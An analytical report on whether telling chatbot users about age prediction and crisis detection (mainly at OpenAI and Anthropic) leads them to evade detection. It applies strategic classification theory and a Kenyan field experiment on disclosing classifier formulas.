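# Measuring whether disclosing teen and crisis detection increases evasion

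## How chatbots detect teenagers and crises, and what users are told

Some chatbots change how they respond based on a user's predicted age or signs of a crisis. Age prediction estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18, regardless of the age they stated. Crisis detection classifies whether a message or conversation shows acute distress, such as suicidal intent. Either can trigger a mode switch, which is a change in the model, rules or features the user gets. For example, the chatbot may decline to play out a romantic scene with a teenager, and an adult who writes about wanting to die may get the next answer from a model they didn't choose.

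Companies differ a lot in how much they tell users about detecting teenagers and crises, and their notices can be divided into three types. In a general notice, the company says that detection exists but not what it relies on. In a signal notice, it says which kinds of signals the detector uses. In a switch notice, it tells a user at the time that the chatbot has switched modes for them. A company can combine these as it likes, for example by announcing every switch without disclosing its signals.

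The obvious argument for telling users little is that disclosure teaches them to avoid detection. If so, a teenager who knows what gives her away will stop doing it, and a person in crisis who knows that the chatbot looks for distress will hide it. This prediction is plausible, but it could be wrong, or right about teenagers and wrong about people in crisis. ChatGPT is a natural first case because its maker, OpenAI, runs detectors for both teenagers and crises, and has told users a good deal about one but rather little about the other.

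### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already got extra protections, so the new system was mainly for those who hadn't. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is typically active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. OpenAI gave these as examples and said deployment would help it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the list could change.

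The list has since changed. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page the company keeps current, gives as examples the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long it has existed. Topics are new, and they are the first item on either list that plainly concerns what people discuss with the chatbot. Apart from the stated age, the January signals could all be read as being about how old the account is and when and how much its owner uses it. OpenAI doesn't publish which topics count, how much weight each signal carries or in which direction it points. The page is therefore a coarse signal notice, and nobody could work out from it how a given conversation affects the estimate.

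New users give a date of birth, and those who state an age from 13 to 17 go straight into the teen version. The system estimates everyone else's age and can revise that estimate later, so an account that has run for months in the adult version may still be moved, even if the user gave an adult birth date. When the system is unsure or has incomplete information, OpenAI defaults to the teen version. That default should raise recall, the share of true cases (real minors, real crises) that a detector catches, but it also places some adults in the teen version. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no figures for either effect.

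In January, OpenAI told users that they could check their settings to see whether it had added safeguards to their account, but it didn't mention sending them a message. It has since added a notice, or at least described one. According to the current help page, a user whose account moves from the adult version to the teen version gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The account stays active, and an Age setting shows which category applies, though the user can't edit the birth date there. OpenAI describes the email and prompt only for accounts that it moves out of the adult version, so a new user placed in the teen version from the start may have to infer this from the settings page or the teen onboarding.

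An adult can have the teen protections removed by verifying their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never sees the ID or the selfie. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the protections and stops running age prediction on that account. Adults who dislike the profiling can therefore end it, but only by giving Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI warns that the protections may stay if the check fails.

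In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen experience would "always" have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. But according to its help page, only adults whose accounts have been moved there can verify at any time, and other users have to check whether their account offers verification. For a while, the mobile apps also showed the option to people who couldn't use it.

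The switch also changes more for users than it used to. The January protections reduced exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content promoting extreme dieting or body shaming. On 18 August 2026 the company named the teen version and added many more features, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version now has break reminders, a rule against using romantic language or implying that the chatbot has feelings, and homework reminders that steer teens who seem to be cutting corners towards a step-by-step study mode. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive notifications in limited high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders.

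This variety matters for measuring evasion because different consequences give teenagers different motives to avoid being classified as minors. A 16-year-old who only wants his algebra homework done may prefer the adult version for reasons unrelated to self-harm or sex. One who fears that his mother will be notified has a much stronger motive. All of this describes how OpenAI intends the system to work, and independent tests are needed to find out whether teen mode turns on when it should.

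### Safety routing in ChatGPT

By September 2025, ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon use the router for safety too. When its system detected signs of acute distress, the router would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its own tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

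That notice was general and appeared in a company blog post. Later that month, users noticed that a model they hadn't picked was answering their emotional messages. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify them when this happened. Users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and a technical review by a user named Lex suggested that harmless emotional or personal prompts were often sent to this model, as were questions about the model's own persona. Other users reported similar results, but these were amateur tests with no known error rate. Paying subscribers were particularly angry. Nield noted in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the switching off and had no clear sign of when it occurred.

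Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied publicly that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch mid-chat to a model designed to take extra care. He added that the system routed each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

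Within a month, the trigger for switching models had widened from signs of acute distress to sensitive and emotional topics. The wider description covers many people who are in no danger. OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations names signs of psychosis and mania, thoughts of suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy emotional attachment to the model. Telling users about a switch only when they ask falls short of notifying them, because they have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. The people who think to ask are presumably those who follow model names closely, and someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to be among them.

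OpenAI last repeated its promise to name the model in its *Model Release Notes* on 3 October 2025, writing that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked". The company wrote that the fast model GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did, so the router would send it sensitive parts of conversations when the user had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o, whose devoted users had complained the loudest. Later entries in the *Model Release Notes*, which run to the end of May 2026, neither renew nor withdraw the promise. In October 2026 OpenAI moved ordinary chats to the newer models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for that month contain nothing about safety routing. The promise appears to be formally in place,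 but it is a year old, and OpenAI's release notes don't make clear whether routing of the 2025 kind still runs.

Users could also see which model had generated an answer by hovering over ChatGPT's Regenerate button, The Decoder reported. In an OpenAI forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users claimed in August 2026 that this label named the wrong model. Nobody has verified those complaints, and they concern a different kind of switching, so they deserve little weight. But they point to a practical problem for anyone studying disclosure, since a notice's effect on behaviour doesn't mean much unless the notice is accurate.

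A bigger difficulty is that asking for the model's name may no longer be enough, because ChatGPT's responses can also depend on notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced these short factual notes, called "safety summaries". A model trained for safety reasoning writes them when it finds context relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to such a concern. ChatGPT can then de-escalate or withhold details when a request looks innocent on its own. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe-response performance across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the absolute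 gains are unknown.

A safety summary changes the response but not the model, so a user who asked which model was active would get an accurate answer without learning that a summary had been used. OpenAI does not describe notifying users when it creates or applies a summary. It does disclose in its blog post that earlier conversations can be taken into account, which comes close to a signal notice but can only change the behaviour of people who come across the post.

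In at least one case, however, OpenAI does tell users when it detects a possible crisis. Users can name an adult as their Trusted Contact. If automated monitoring then finds signs of a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify that person and encourages the user to reach out to them first-hand. Users thus get direct notice at the moment of detection, in the situation where one might most fear that a warning would stop them from talking openly.

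### How Anthropic does it

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, has made different choices on both counts. Its crisis detector is a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs such as possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When the classifier finds them, Anthropic displays a banner that directs the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Because the change is itself a visible notice, users are unlikely to miss it.

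Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18. At first, it said it flagged users who revealed in conversation that they were younger and disabled their accounts after a review confirmed it, while it developed a classifier for subtler signs. Its current help page, *Age assurance on Claude*, says that Anthropic disables accounts on "indicators of minor activity" and emails users a link to Yoti, an age-verification firm. Users who pass get their accounts back. The page doesn't say what the indicators are. Anthropic therefore gives general notice and switch notice but no signal notice, except that it tells users when their phone's app store has reported them as under 18.

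The two companies therefore differ in what they reveal and in what happens to users they detect. A 17-year-old detected on ChatGPT loses some features, while one detected on Claude loses the account. If researchers found more evasion on one service than on the other, the wording of the notices would be only one of several possible explanations.

### Evasion, error correction and withdrawal

People who learn that a detector exists can react in several ways, but the argument for secrecy concerns only evasion, which means changing one's words or behaviour to avoid or undo a correct classification. For example, a 15-year-old evades detection if ChatGPT has correctly placed her in teen mode and she changes how she uses the account until the system classifies her as an adult.

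Error correction means changing one's words or behaviour, or verifying one's age, to undo a wrong classification. After the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers stuck in teen mode. An adult who verifies their age by sending Persona a selfie is correcting an error, as OpenAI invites them to do.

Withdrawal means saying less, leaving the conversation or leaving the service, without trying to get past the detector. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who would sooner cancel the subscription and delete the account than supply a selfie, but it is unknown whether the user did so. Real minors and people in crisis can withdraw too. If a teenager hears that her parents may get a notification and stops telling the chatbot how she feels, that may be worse for her safety than evasion.

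Whether passing an age check counts as evasion or error correction depends on the user's age, which the company often doesn't know. Its records show the same event whether a 40-year-old passes the check to correct an error or a 16-year-old passes it to evade detection. Since OpenAI's system defaults to teen mode when in doubt, a fair number of the people trying to leave teen mode may well be adults. In its January announcement, the company mentioned "attempts to bypass our safeguards" without giving a count, and a count would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of those users were under 18.

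Crisis detection is even less clear-cut, because it has no counterpart to Persona. A novelist whose funeral scene sends her to a more cautious model can't upload a document to show that she is fine. She can only rephrase, as a person in danger would to avoid the same switch. The two behaviours look alike in the conversation, and the difference lies in the writer's state of mind.

A study that lumps these reactions together can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical example, 100 minors use a chatbot and the detector catches 80 of them, a recall of 80%. The company then publishes the signals the detector uses. If five of the 80 change their behavior and avoid detection, recall drops to 75%. If five of the 80 close their accounts instead, the detector catches 75 of the remaining 95, so recall falls to about 79% even though nobody evaded detection. If 50 misclassified adults verify their age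 after reading the notice, recall stays the same, but the number of people who left teen mode rises by 50. A company that looked only at that number could mistake the rise for a large increase in evasion.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that telling users more about detection causes a larger share of true cases to evade it than if the company had told them less. True cases exclude misclassified adults. Because the claim is causal, testing it requires comparing people who got the notice with similar people who didn't. It also has to be tested separately for each level of notice and each detector. If we found that a signal notice helps teenagers pass as adults, we would still know very little about whether a switch notice makes a suicidal person hide what they feel.

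If disclosure does increase evasion, companies would have a real reason to withhold whichever details cause the increase. If describing the detector's signals lowers recall but disclosing its existence doesn't, a company could justify keeping the signals vague but not concealing the detector. Legislators drafting a duty to disclose would also need to know this, because a badly placed duty could leave more minors and more people in crisis unrecognised. The size of the effect would matter as much as its direction. Missing one more real minor in a thousand might be acceptable if the same notice let thousands of adults out of a mode they were wrongly placed in, but missing one more in five would not be.

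If disclosure doesn't increase evasion, the main safety argument for not telling users about detection is gone, but the drawbacks of not telling them remain. An adult can't correct a classification he doesn't know about. People who talk to a chatbot during a crisis get a different or more guarded respondent and can't tell why the tone has changed. Companies might still have other reasons to withhold a notice, such as the worry that telling people the system has detected their distress would hurt them or make them withdraw. A company that relied on that worry would need to support it with separate evidence, since it isn't about evasion.

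## When disclosure should lead to evasion: theory

The worry about evasion is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads, which raises the count without making the child any better prepared.

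### A person who weighs gain against cost

Strategic classification is a game in two moves. First, a company publishes a classifier f, a rule that takes what the company can observe about a person (their features, x) and returns +1 for the decision the person wants or −1 for the one they don't. Then the person, who knows the rule, may change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). They pick whatever leaves them best off:

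Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [f(x′) − c(x, x′)]

Δ(x) stands for the features the person presents, and "argmax" means the x′ that makes the bracket largest. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so a person who faces a −1 makes the lowest-cost change that gets a +1 if that cost is below 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Someone who would get the +1 anyway also changes nothing. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) keeps *Strategic Classification*'s assumption that people always make their best response to a published rule.

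Suppose a chatbot company gives every account a score from 0 to 10 and puts accounts below 6 in teen mode. All minors start below 6 and all adults above it. Raising a score by one point involves 0.5 units of effort and inconvenience, and leaving teen mode is worth 2 units to a minor. A minor who starts at 3 needs three more points, or 1.5 units of effort and inconvenience, so she evades. A minor who starts at 1 would need 2.5 units, so she doesn't try. Every minor who starts above 2 gets out of teen mode.

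The company can anticipate this and raise the cut-off. If the new cut-off is 10, the minor at 3 would need 3.5 units of effort to reach it and gives up. But an adult at 7, whom the company used to leave alone, now needs 1.5 units to escape teen mode. If all such adults make that effort, the company is as accurate as it was before, but those adults are worse off.

To set the bar correctly, the company also has to know the cost function, which describes how hard each change is for people. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for setting the bar under some cost functions, but proved that even a good approximation is computationally intractable in general. Cost functions can be estimated from behaviour, as researchers did for smartphone habits in a field experiment in Kenya.

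Chatbot users never know the whole rule, so to compare notices we have to add what a person believes. Let B be how much better the wanted decision is than the unwanted one, p the chance she gives herself if she changes nothing, and p′ the chance she gives herself if she makes the change. She makes it when

(p′ − p) × B > c(x, x′)

Suppose B = 2 and a change costs 0.5. A minor who thinks the change would raise her chances from 10% to 20% expects to gain 0.2, so she doesn't make it. If a list of signals convinces her that the change would raise her chances to 60%, she expects to gain 1 and makes it. Disclosure can also work through p. A minor who assumes she already has the adult version sees little to gain from a change until a message tells her she doesn't have it.

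### Four conditions for gaming

A gain larger than the cost isn't enough to make disclosure harmful, because the person might deserve the better decision. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of cases, even after substantial disclosure. By gaming they mean strategic behaviour that wins a decision the person shouldn't get, which is close to what evasion means here. They count error correction as a benefit of disclosure. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) they restate four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure seriously increases gaming:

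1. The company relies on a proxy, a stand-in for what it really wants to know, and the proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change in ways that improve their chances.
3. Changing those features is worth the cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more eligible without making them more eligible.

Accurate proxies are usually also hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can publish the rule safely, because hardly anyone without that devotion would put in the hours. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor proxy for devotion even if the rule were secret.

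People can't change their age, but they can change the signals a company uses to predict it, to varying degrees. The table applies the four conditions to three signals on OpenAI's lists and to explicit statements of crisis.

| Signal | Imperfect proxy? | Can users change it? | Is the change cheap? | Does true eligibility stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Yes, very | Only by waiting | No | No, since the user gets older too |
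| Time of use | Yes | Partly | Seldom, because school, work and sleep fix much of it | Yes |
| Topics | Yes | Yes | Depends on how much the user wants to discuss them | Yes |
| Explicit crisis statements | Less so | Yes | Little effort, but possibly a loss of help | Usually |

Account age meets only one of the four conditions, so disclosing it barely helps anyone evade detection. Time of use is more vulnerable to evasion in principle, but OpenAI looks at patterns over time, so a teenager would have to keep up an inconvenient routine for an uncertain benefit.

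Topics come closest to meeting all four. But a user who avoids a topic may have to give up what they came to the chatbot to discuss. Hardt and colleagues found the same tradeoff in spam, where a sender can remove the link that identifies a message as spam, but the message is then much less useful to him. OpenAI's list is also too coarse for a user to work out which change would help, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that systems with many variables are harder to game for this reason.

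Someone who writes that they want to die often means it, so an explicit crisis statement is a fairly good proxy for being suicidal. Good proxies are normally hard to game, but Cofone and Strandburg allow one exception, which they illustrate with a hideout that only gang members use. Being seen there is strong evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police know the address and moves. Crisis statements could be fragile in a similar way, because they depend on the person's willingness to make them. People might keep making them after disclosure, though, because wanting a reply gives them a strong reason to.

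The fourth condition also needs care in crisis cases. If a user sees Anthropic's helpline banner, calls the number and comes back calmer, his later messages will contain fewer signs of distress. A researcher who counted only those signs would record his improvement as evasion.

### What each kind of notice adds

A teenager who reads a general notice about age prediction learns that the company is estimating her age, but not what she could change to avoid detection, so the second condition fails. The notice may still give her a motive to evade by making her less sure that the company will accept her stated age.

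For crisis detection, general notice reveals almost as much as signal notice, because anyone who hears that a chatbot looks for signs of suicidal intent can guess that writing about suicide is one of them. It is therefore much easier for a company to keep the signals vague when it discloses an age detector than when it discloses a crisis detector.

A signal notice about age can meet the second condition only for signals a user can change. Cofone and Strandburg recommend high-level descriptions as the most cautious kind of detailed disclosure, and OpenAI's list is high-level. A company could make such a list even safer by naming only signals that are hard to change, though users who wanted to correct an error would then learn less.

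A switch notice reveals the outcome to users but not the signals behind it. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, which is one reason they conclude that "secrecy is not a robust solution". How much a user can learn depends on how often she gets a result and how soon. A banner that appears right after a message gives quick feedback. An email about an age estimate based on weeks of use gives her a single result and little idea of the cause. She does learn from the email that she has something to gain by acting, as does every adult who gets it by mistake.

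How often a system makes each kind of error matters to the argument. Cofone and Strandburg consider a system that often denies people a decision they deserve and seldom grants one they don't. OpenAI's default to teen mode should produce that pattern, which leaves many errors to correct. The default also makes OpenAI's fear of gaming more believable, because the company has evidently tried to avoid the errors that gaming would add. OpenAI could publish both error rates without helping anyone evade detection, since a user can't act on an error rate.

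### Results that cut against secrecy

So far secrecy has looked harmless to accuracy, whatever it does to users. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that it can make a classifier worse. They study a company that raises the bar in anticipation of gaming but keeps the rule to itself. Users then guess the rule from what they can see, such as how friends with similar features fared. If f is the real rule and f̂ the users' guess, the "price of opacity" is

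err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

that is, the error rate when users respond to their guess, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. When the price is positive, the company would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

For instance, the adult at 7 in the earlier example needs three more points, but if she doesn't know what earns points, she may change the wrong thing or stop just short of the line, and so remain in teen mode. Even a small mistake about the cut-off can matter. People who change go no further than they think they have to, so they cluster at the supposed cut-off, and if it is slightly off, the whole cluster can end up on the wrong side. Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases the classifier's error whenever the share of people whose outcome depends on knowing the rule exceeds twice the open classifier's error rate.

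They also simulated borrowers' responses using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each borrower had few examples to learn from, and still by about 4 points when each had 4,096. One simulated borrower would have got her loan if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused as well. With one artificial population, however, secrecy raised accuracy no matter how many examples people saw.

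For the claim about evasion, who bears these errors matters more than how many there are. With the same classifier, a user who knows the rule has every option a guessing user has, and can choose better among them. Anyone who gets the wanted decision by guessing would also have got it by knowing the rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove the corresponding result, that wherever the outcomes differ, the person gets the wanted decision under disclosure and not under secrecy. In age prediction, secrecy can therefore keep more adults in teen mode but can't let more minors out of it, so recall on minors stays the same or goes up. Their result is a strong argument against secrecy if a company cares about misclassified adults, but gives no reason to avoid secrecy if the company cares only about catching minors.

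It also applies only to a company that has raised its detection threshold to allow for users changing their behaviour. If OpenAI trained its detector on ordinary behaviour and few users try to change theirs, keeping quiet may not reduce the detector's accuracy.

In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) also find that disclosure can help, but for a different reason. In their model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants and looks at two features. The first, such as education, makes people more productive, and talented applicants acquire it more easily. The second only correlates with talent, and anyone who knows the firm uses it can fake it with almost no effort. While the algorithm is secret, talented applicants can rely on the second feature and invest less in the first. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, untalented applicants fake the second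 feature, so it no longer helps the firm identify talent, and talented applicants have to invest more in the first to stand out. The firm can end up with better hires. This can happen even when the second feature was a strong predictor of talent, because talented applicants had then been investing least in the first.

Part of this mechanism has no counterpart in age prediction. Applicants can become more productive, but a 15-year-old can't make herself 18. The part about standing out does apply, because adults can prove their age much more easily than minors can. If disclosure sent adults to verification, the company could sort people by a check that is harder to fake and rely less on topics and hours. Wang and colleagues also find that in most cases where the firm gains from transparency, the applicants lose, because the burden of standing out falls on them. An adult who has to hand over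 a selfie or an ID is in much the same position. In a crisis there is nothing to verify, so this argument for openness doesn't apply to crisis detection.

Secrecy may still be right in some cases. Cofone and Strandburg, who are sceptical of most claims about gaming, accept that "sometimes, a secret, gameable proxy is the social optimum", because a better proxy would be too hard or expensive to build. They place the burden on the company to explain why gaming is more likely than error correction. A company that detects teenagers by topic could perhaps meet that burden, but it would be much harder for a company that wouldn't admit to having a detector.

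### When the user isn't after a better classification

All these models describe a person who wants one particular decision and calculates how to get it. This is a fair description of a loan applicant and a passable one of a 16-year-old who wants the adult version. It fits someone in crisis poorly, partly because they may not want any particular decision.

Some people who tell a chatbot that they are suicidal want help. They prefer to be detected, so B changes sign and a notice gives them a reason to speak more plainly. Others want privacy, and may care much less about which model replies than about whether anyone else will find out. Others want a particular answer, or a few more messages from the model they are used to. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the framework to people who differ in which outcome they prefer, so it can handle such a mixture but can't determine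 what the mixture is. When a company doesn't know what people want, it can't compute their responses in advance and has to learn from what they do, as *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out.

This mixture of evasion and openness could easily mislead a researcher. Suppose the detector catches 70 of 100 people in crisis. After a notice, six of the 70 hide their distress, while six of the other 30 state theirs openly because they now expect it to get them help. The notice has changed what 12 people said, but recall is still 70%, so a researcher who looked only at recall would conclude that the notice did nothing. The six who hid their distress may be the ones who most needed to be detected.

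The basic model also omits the option to leave, although a chatbot user can close the window. In the model, a person presents either the same features or different ones, and the company classifies the person either way. For someone who wants privacy, saying nothing is often easier than saying something misleading, so many people the model would count as evading may in practice withdraw.

The theory also assumes that users calculate rationally. Ghalme and colleagues leave users of limited rationality to future work, and acute distress probably limits rationality further. A desperate person may not remember a notice from last month, in which case the notice will have less effect than the theory implies. A frightened reader could also misread "we look for signs of distress" to mean that the company will call the police, and go silent. The effect would then be larger than the theory implies,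 though better wording might prevent the misreading.

### Predictions that data could refute

Even with these gaps, the theory makes predictions specific enough to be wrong:

1. For age prediction, a signal notice changes minors' behaviour more than a general notice does, and a general notice hardly changes it. If the two have equal effects, minors are reacting to the idea of surveillance and not to information about the detector.
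2. After a signal notice, users change the signals it names, and mostly the cheap ones. Topics should shift more than hours of use. If signals that the notice didn't mention shift just as much, people are probably withdrawing.
3. For crisis detection, general and signal notices have similar effects, since people can guess the main signal anyway.
4. A switch notice about age leads a larger share of misclassified adults than of correctly classified minors to leave teen mode, because adults can prove their age more cheaply. If the shares are similar, verification isn't separating the two groups.
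5. Evasion after switch notices grows with the number a user has seen. If the tenth has no more effect than the first, users aren't learning the rule from its results.
6. With the same notice, minors evade more when they expect the company to alert a parent than when they expect break reminders. If the stakes make no difference, then weighing gain against cost is the wrong description of what teenagers do.
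7. In a crisis, notice makes people who want help easier to detect and people who want privacy harder to detect. If it makes nearly everyone harder to detect, the simple model with a single shared goal was right after all, and companies have a much better reason to say little about crisis detection than the mixture of motives suggests.

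## Experiments that told people how a system judged them

To test the theory, researchers have to change what people know about a classifier and keep everything else the same. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya that did this with 1,557 smartphone owners. It is the closest precedent for a trial of disclosure because the researchers randomly chose which participants learned the classifier's rule, although it did not involve chatbots.

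The experiment was modelled on digital credit, small loans that a lender's app grants or refuses after analysing how the applicant uses their phone. Keeping the approval rule secret doesn't always protect it. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months until he worked out the algorithm. He then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

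### The field experiment in Kenya

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave out rewards instead. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app called Smart Sensing. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of how participants used their phones, including when they called and texted, which apps they used and how full the battery was.

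Every Wednesday the app offered participants a challenge, and those who accepted then saw what it was. In control weeks they got a flat sum whatever they did. In other weeks of the first phase, the researchers paid for a single behaviour, for instance by giving 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

In the last phase, the reward depended on how the app classified the participant. One challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". Others rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was intelligent, married or had advanced technical skills. The payment rose smoothly with the score, with no cut-off.

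The researchers decided at random who would learn the formula. In the secret condition, people knew what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. In the disclosed condition, they also got the formula in plain language and a screen with sliders that showed what any number of calls or texts would pay. The researchers never gave the secret version of the income challenge to anyone who had already seen the formula for income. The experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, shows that they planned in advance to vary transparency.

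### Estimating what each change costs

The weeks that rewarded a single behaviour let the researchers estimate the cost function that strategic classification requires. Suppose a participant earns β for each extra text she sends, and sending d extra texts costs her ½cd² in money and bother. The cost grows with the square of d because the first few extra texts are easy and the hundredth is a nuisance. She comes out best if she maximises

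βd − ½cd²

which gives d = β/c. The researchers set β at random and the app recorded d, so they could work out c for each behaviour.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. The researchers estimated that one extra cent per text would get a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one extra cent per call would get only about two more calls. People found it harder to receive more calls than to make more, since receiving calls depends on others, and they hardly changed the average length of their calls. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. When the researchers paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. So a signal that a notice doesn't mention can shift without anyone withdrawing, although most such side effects in Kenya were too small to tell from chance.

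Participants also varied in their ability to game the system, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. But self-rated skill only weakly predicted this ability, as participants who called their technical skills advanced had an average advantage of only 9%.

People were also poor at guessing how hard behavior is to change. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how much Kenyans would change various phone habits for money. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each habit. A chatbot company may likewise misjudge which signals are easy to fake when it decides which ones to publish.

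With these costs, the researchers built two kinds of formula. The standard one used LASSO, a common method that selects the few measures that best predict an outcome in the existing data. The robust one used the measures and weights that should predict best after people had responded to them. The standard income formula added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust formula kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents. It also added a similar deduction for evening texts, which people found somewhat harder to change.

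### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers recorded participants' real characteristics at the start, so they could compare what each person earned with what they would have earned under a perfect classifier. They summarised the differences as a root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Formula | Participants | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
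| Standard | All | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | All | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Standard | Only those never paid earlier for a behaviour in the formula | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| Robust | Only those never paid earlier for a behaviour in the formula | $4.41 | $4.11 |

Among all participants, disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Replacing a secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one would raise the error from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3%. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), also reported 23% for disclosing the standard formula, but about 8% for the same switch to the robust one. Disclosing the robust formula raised its error by 11% compared with keeping it secret.

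The 23% is less certain than its standard error suggests, and it isn't a sound basis for policy because the harm from disclosure disappears in a reasonable check. Many participants had already earned money in the first phase by changing behaviours that later appeared in a formula. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison without these participants, which gives the last two rows of the table. The robust formula still does better than the standard one, but the error is now lower when the formula is disclosed than when it is secret. That reversal is probably noise, since the estimate for the secret standard formula is very imprecise in this group, and leaving out a seventh of the observations oddly raises that formula's error by a third.

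The choice of challenges may also have raised the figure. The researchers preferred outcomes for which the standard and robust formulas differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to favour formulas sensitive to gaming. For the income challenge alone, disclosure raised the standard formula's error by about 4%, which is well within the noise.

Participants also gamed the standard formulas much less than the cost model predicted. If everyone had responded as the estimates implied, the error would have reached $7.78, more than double the $3.66 expected if nobody changed their behaviour. The actual error was $4.64, even though participants had the exact formula, a calculator and a cash reward. The model was much more accurate for the robust formulas, predicting a rise of 9.8% against an observed 9.3%. Calculations that assume perfect responses may therefore greatly exaggerate the harm from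 disclosure when a detector wasn't designed with gaming in mind.

Knowing the formula seems to have helped people mainly by correcting their guesses. When it was secret, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4% when people knew it. But statistically significant changes in that direction rose only from 14.0% to 16.7% of all estimated changes, while significant changes in the wrong direction fell from 21.1% to 3.5%. This fits Ghalme and colleagues' argument that people who have to guess a rule often change the wrong thing.

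### Which kind of notice the Kenyan experiment tested

At least some messages in the secret condition told people that the app would judge them by "your calls, texts, and app use". That is about as specific as OpenAI's list of topics, hours and account age, and neither gives the signals' weights or directions. People in the secret condition therefore got what this report calls a coarse signal notice, while those in the disclosed condition got far more information than any chatbot company has offered or any of the three kinds of notice requires.

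The 23% is therefore the effect of disclosing the complete formula rather than only a coarse notice of the signals. The best available comparison for the coarse notice alone is between control weeks, when people had no reason to change their behavior, and weeks when they were offered a reward but the formula stayed secret. The standard formula's error was $3.66 in control weeks and $3.78 with the reward, a 3% increase. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers collected the control data earlier and the reward changed along with the information. But it gives no sign that people can game the formula much when they know only broad categories, even when paid to try.

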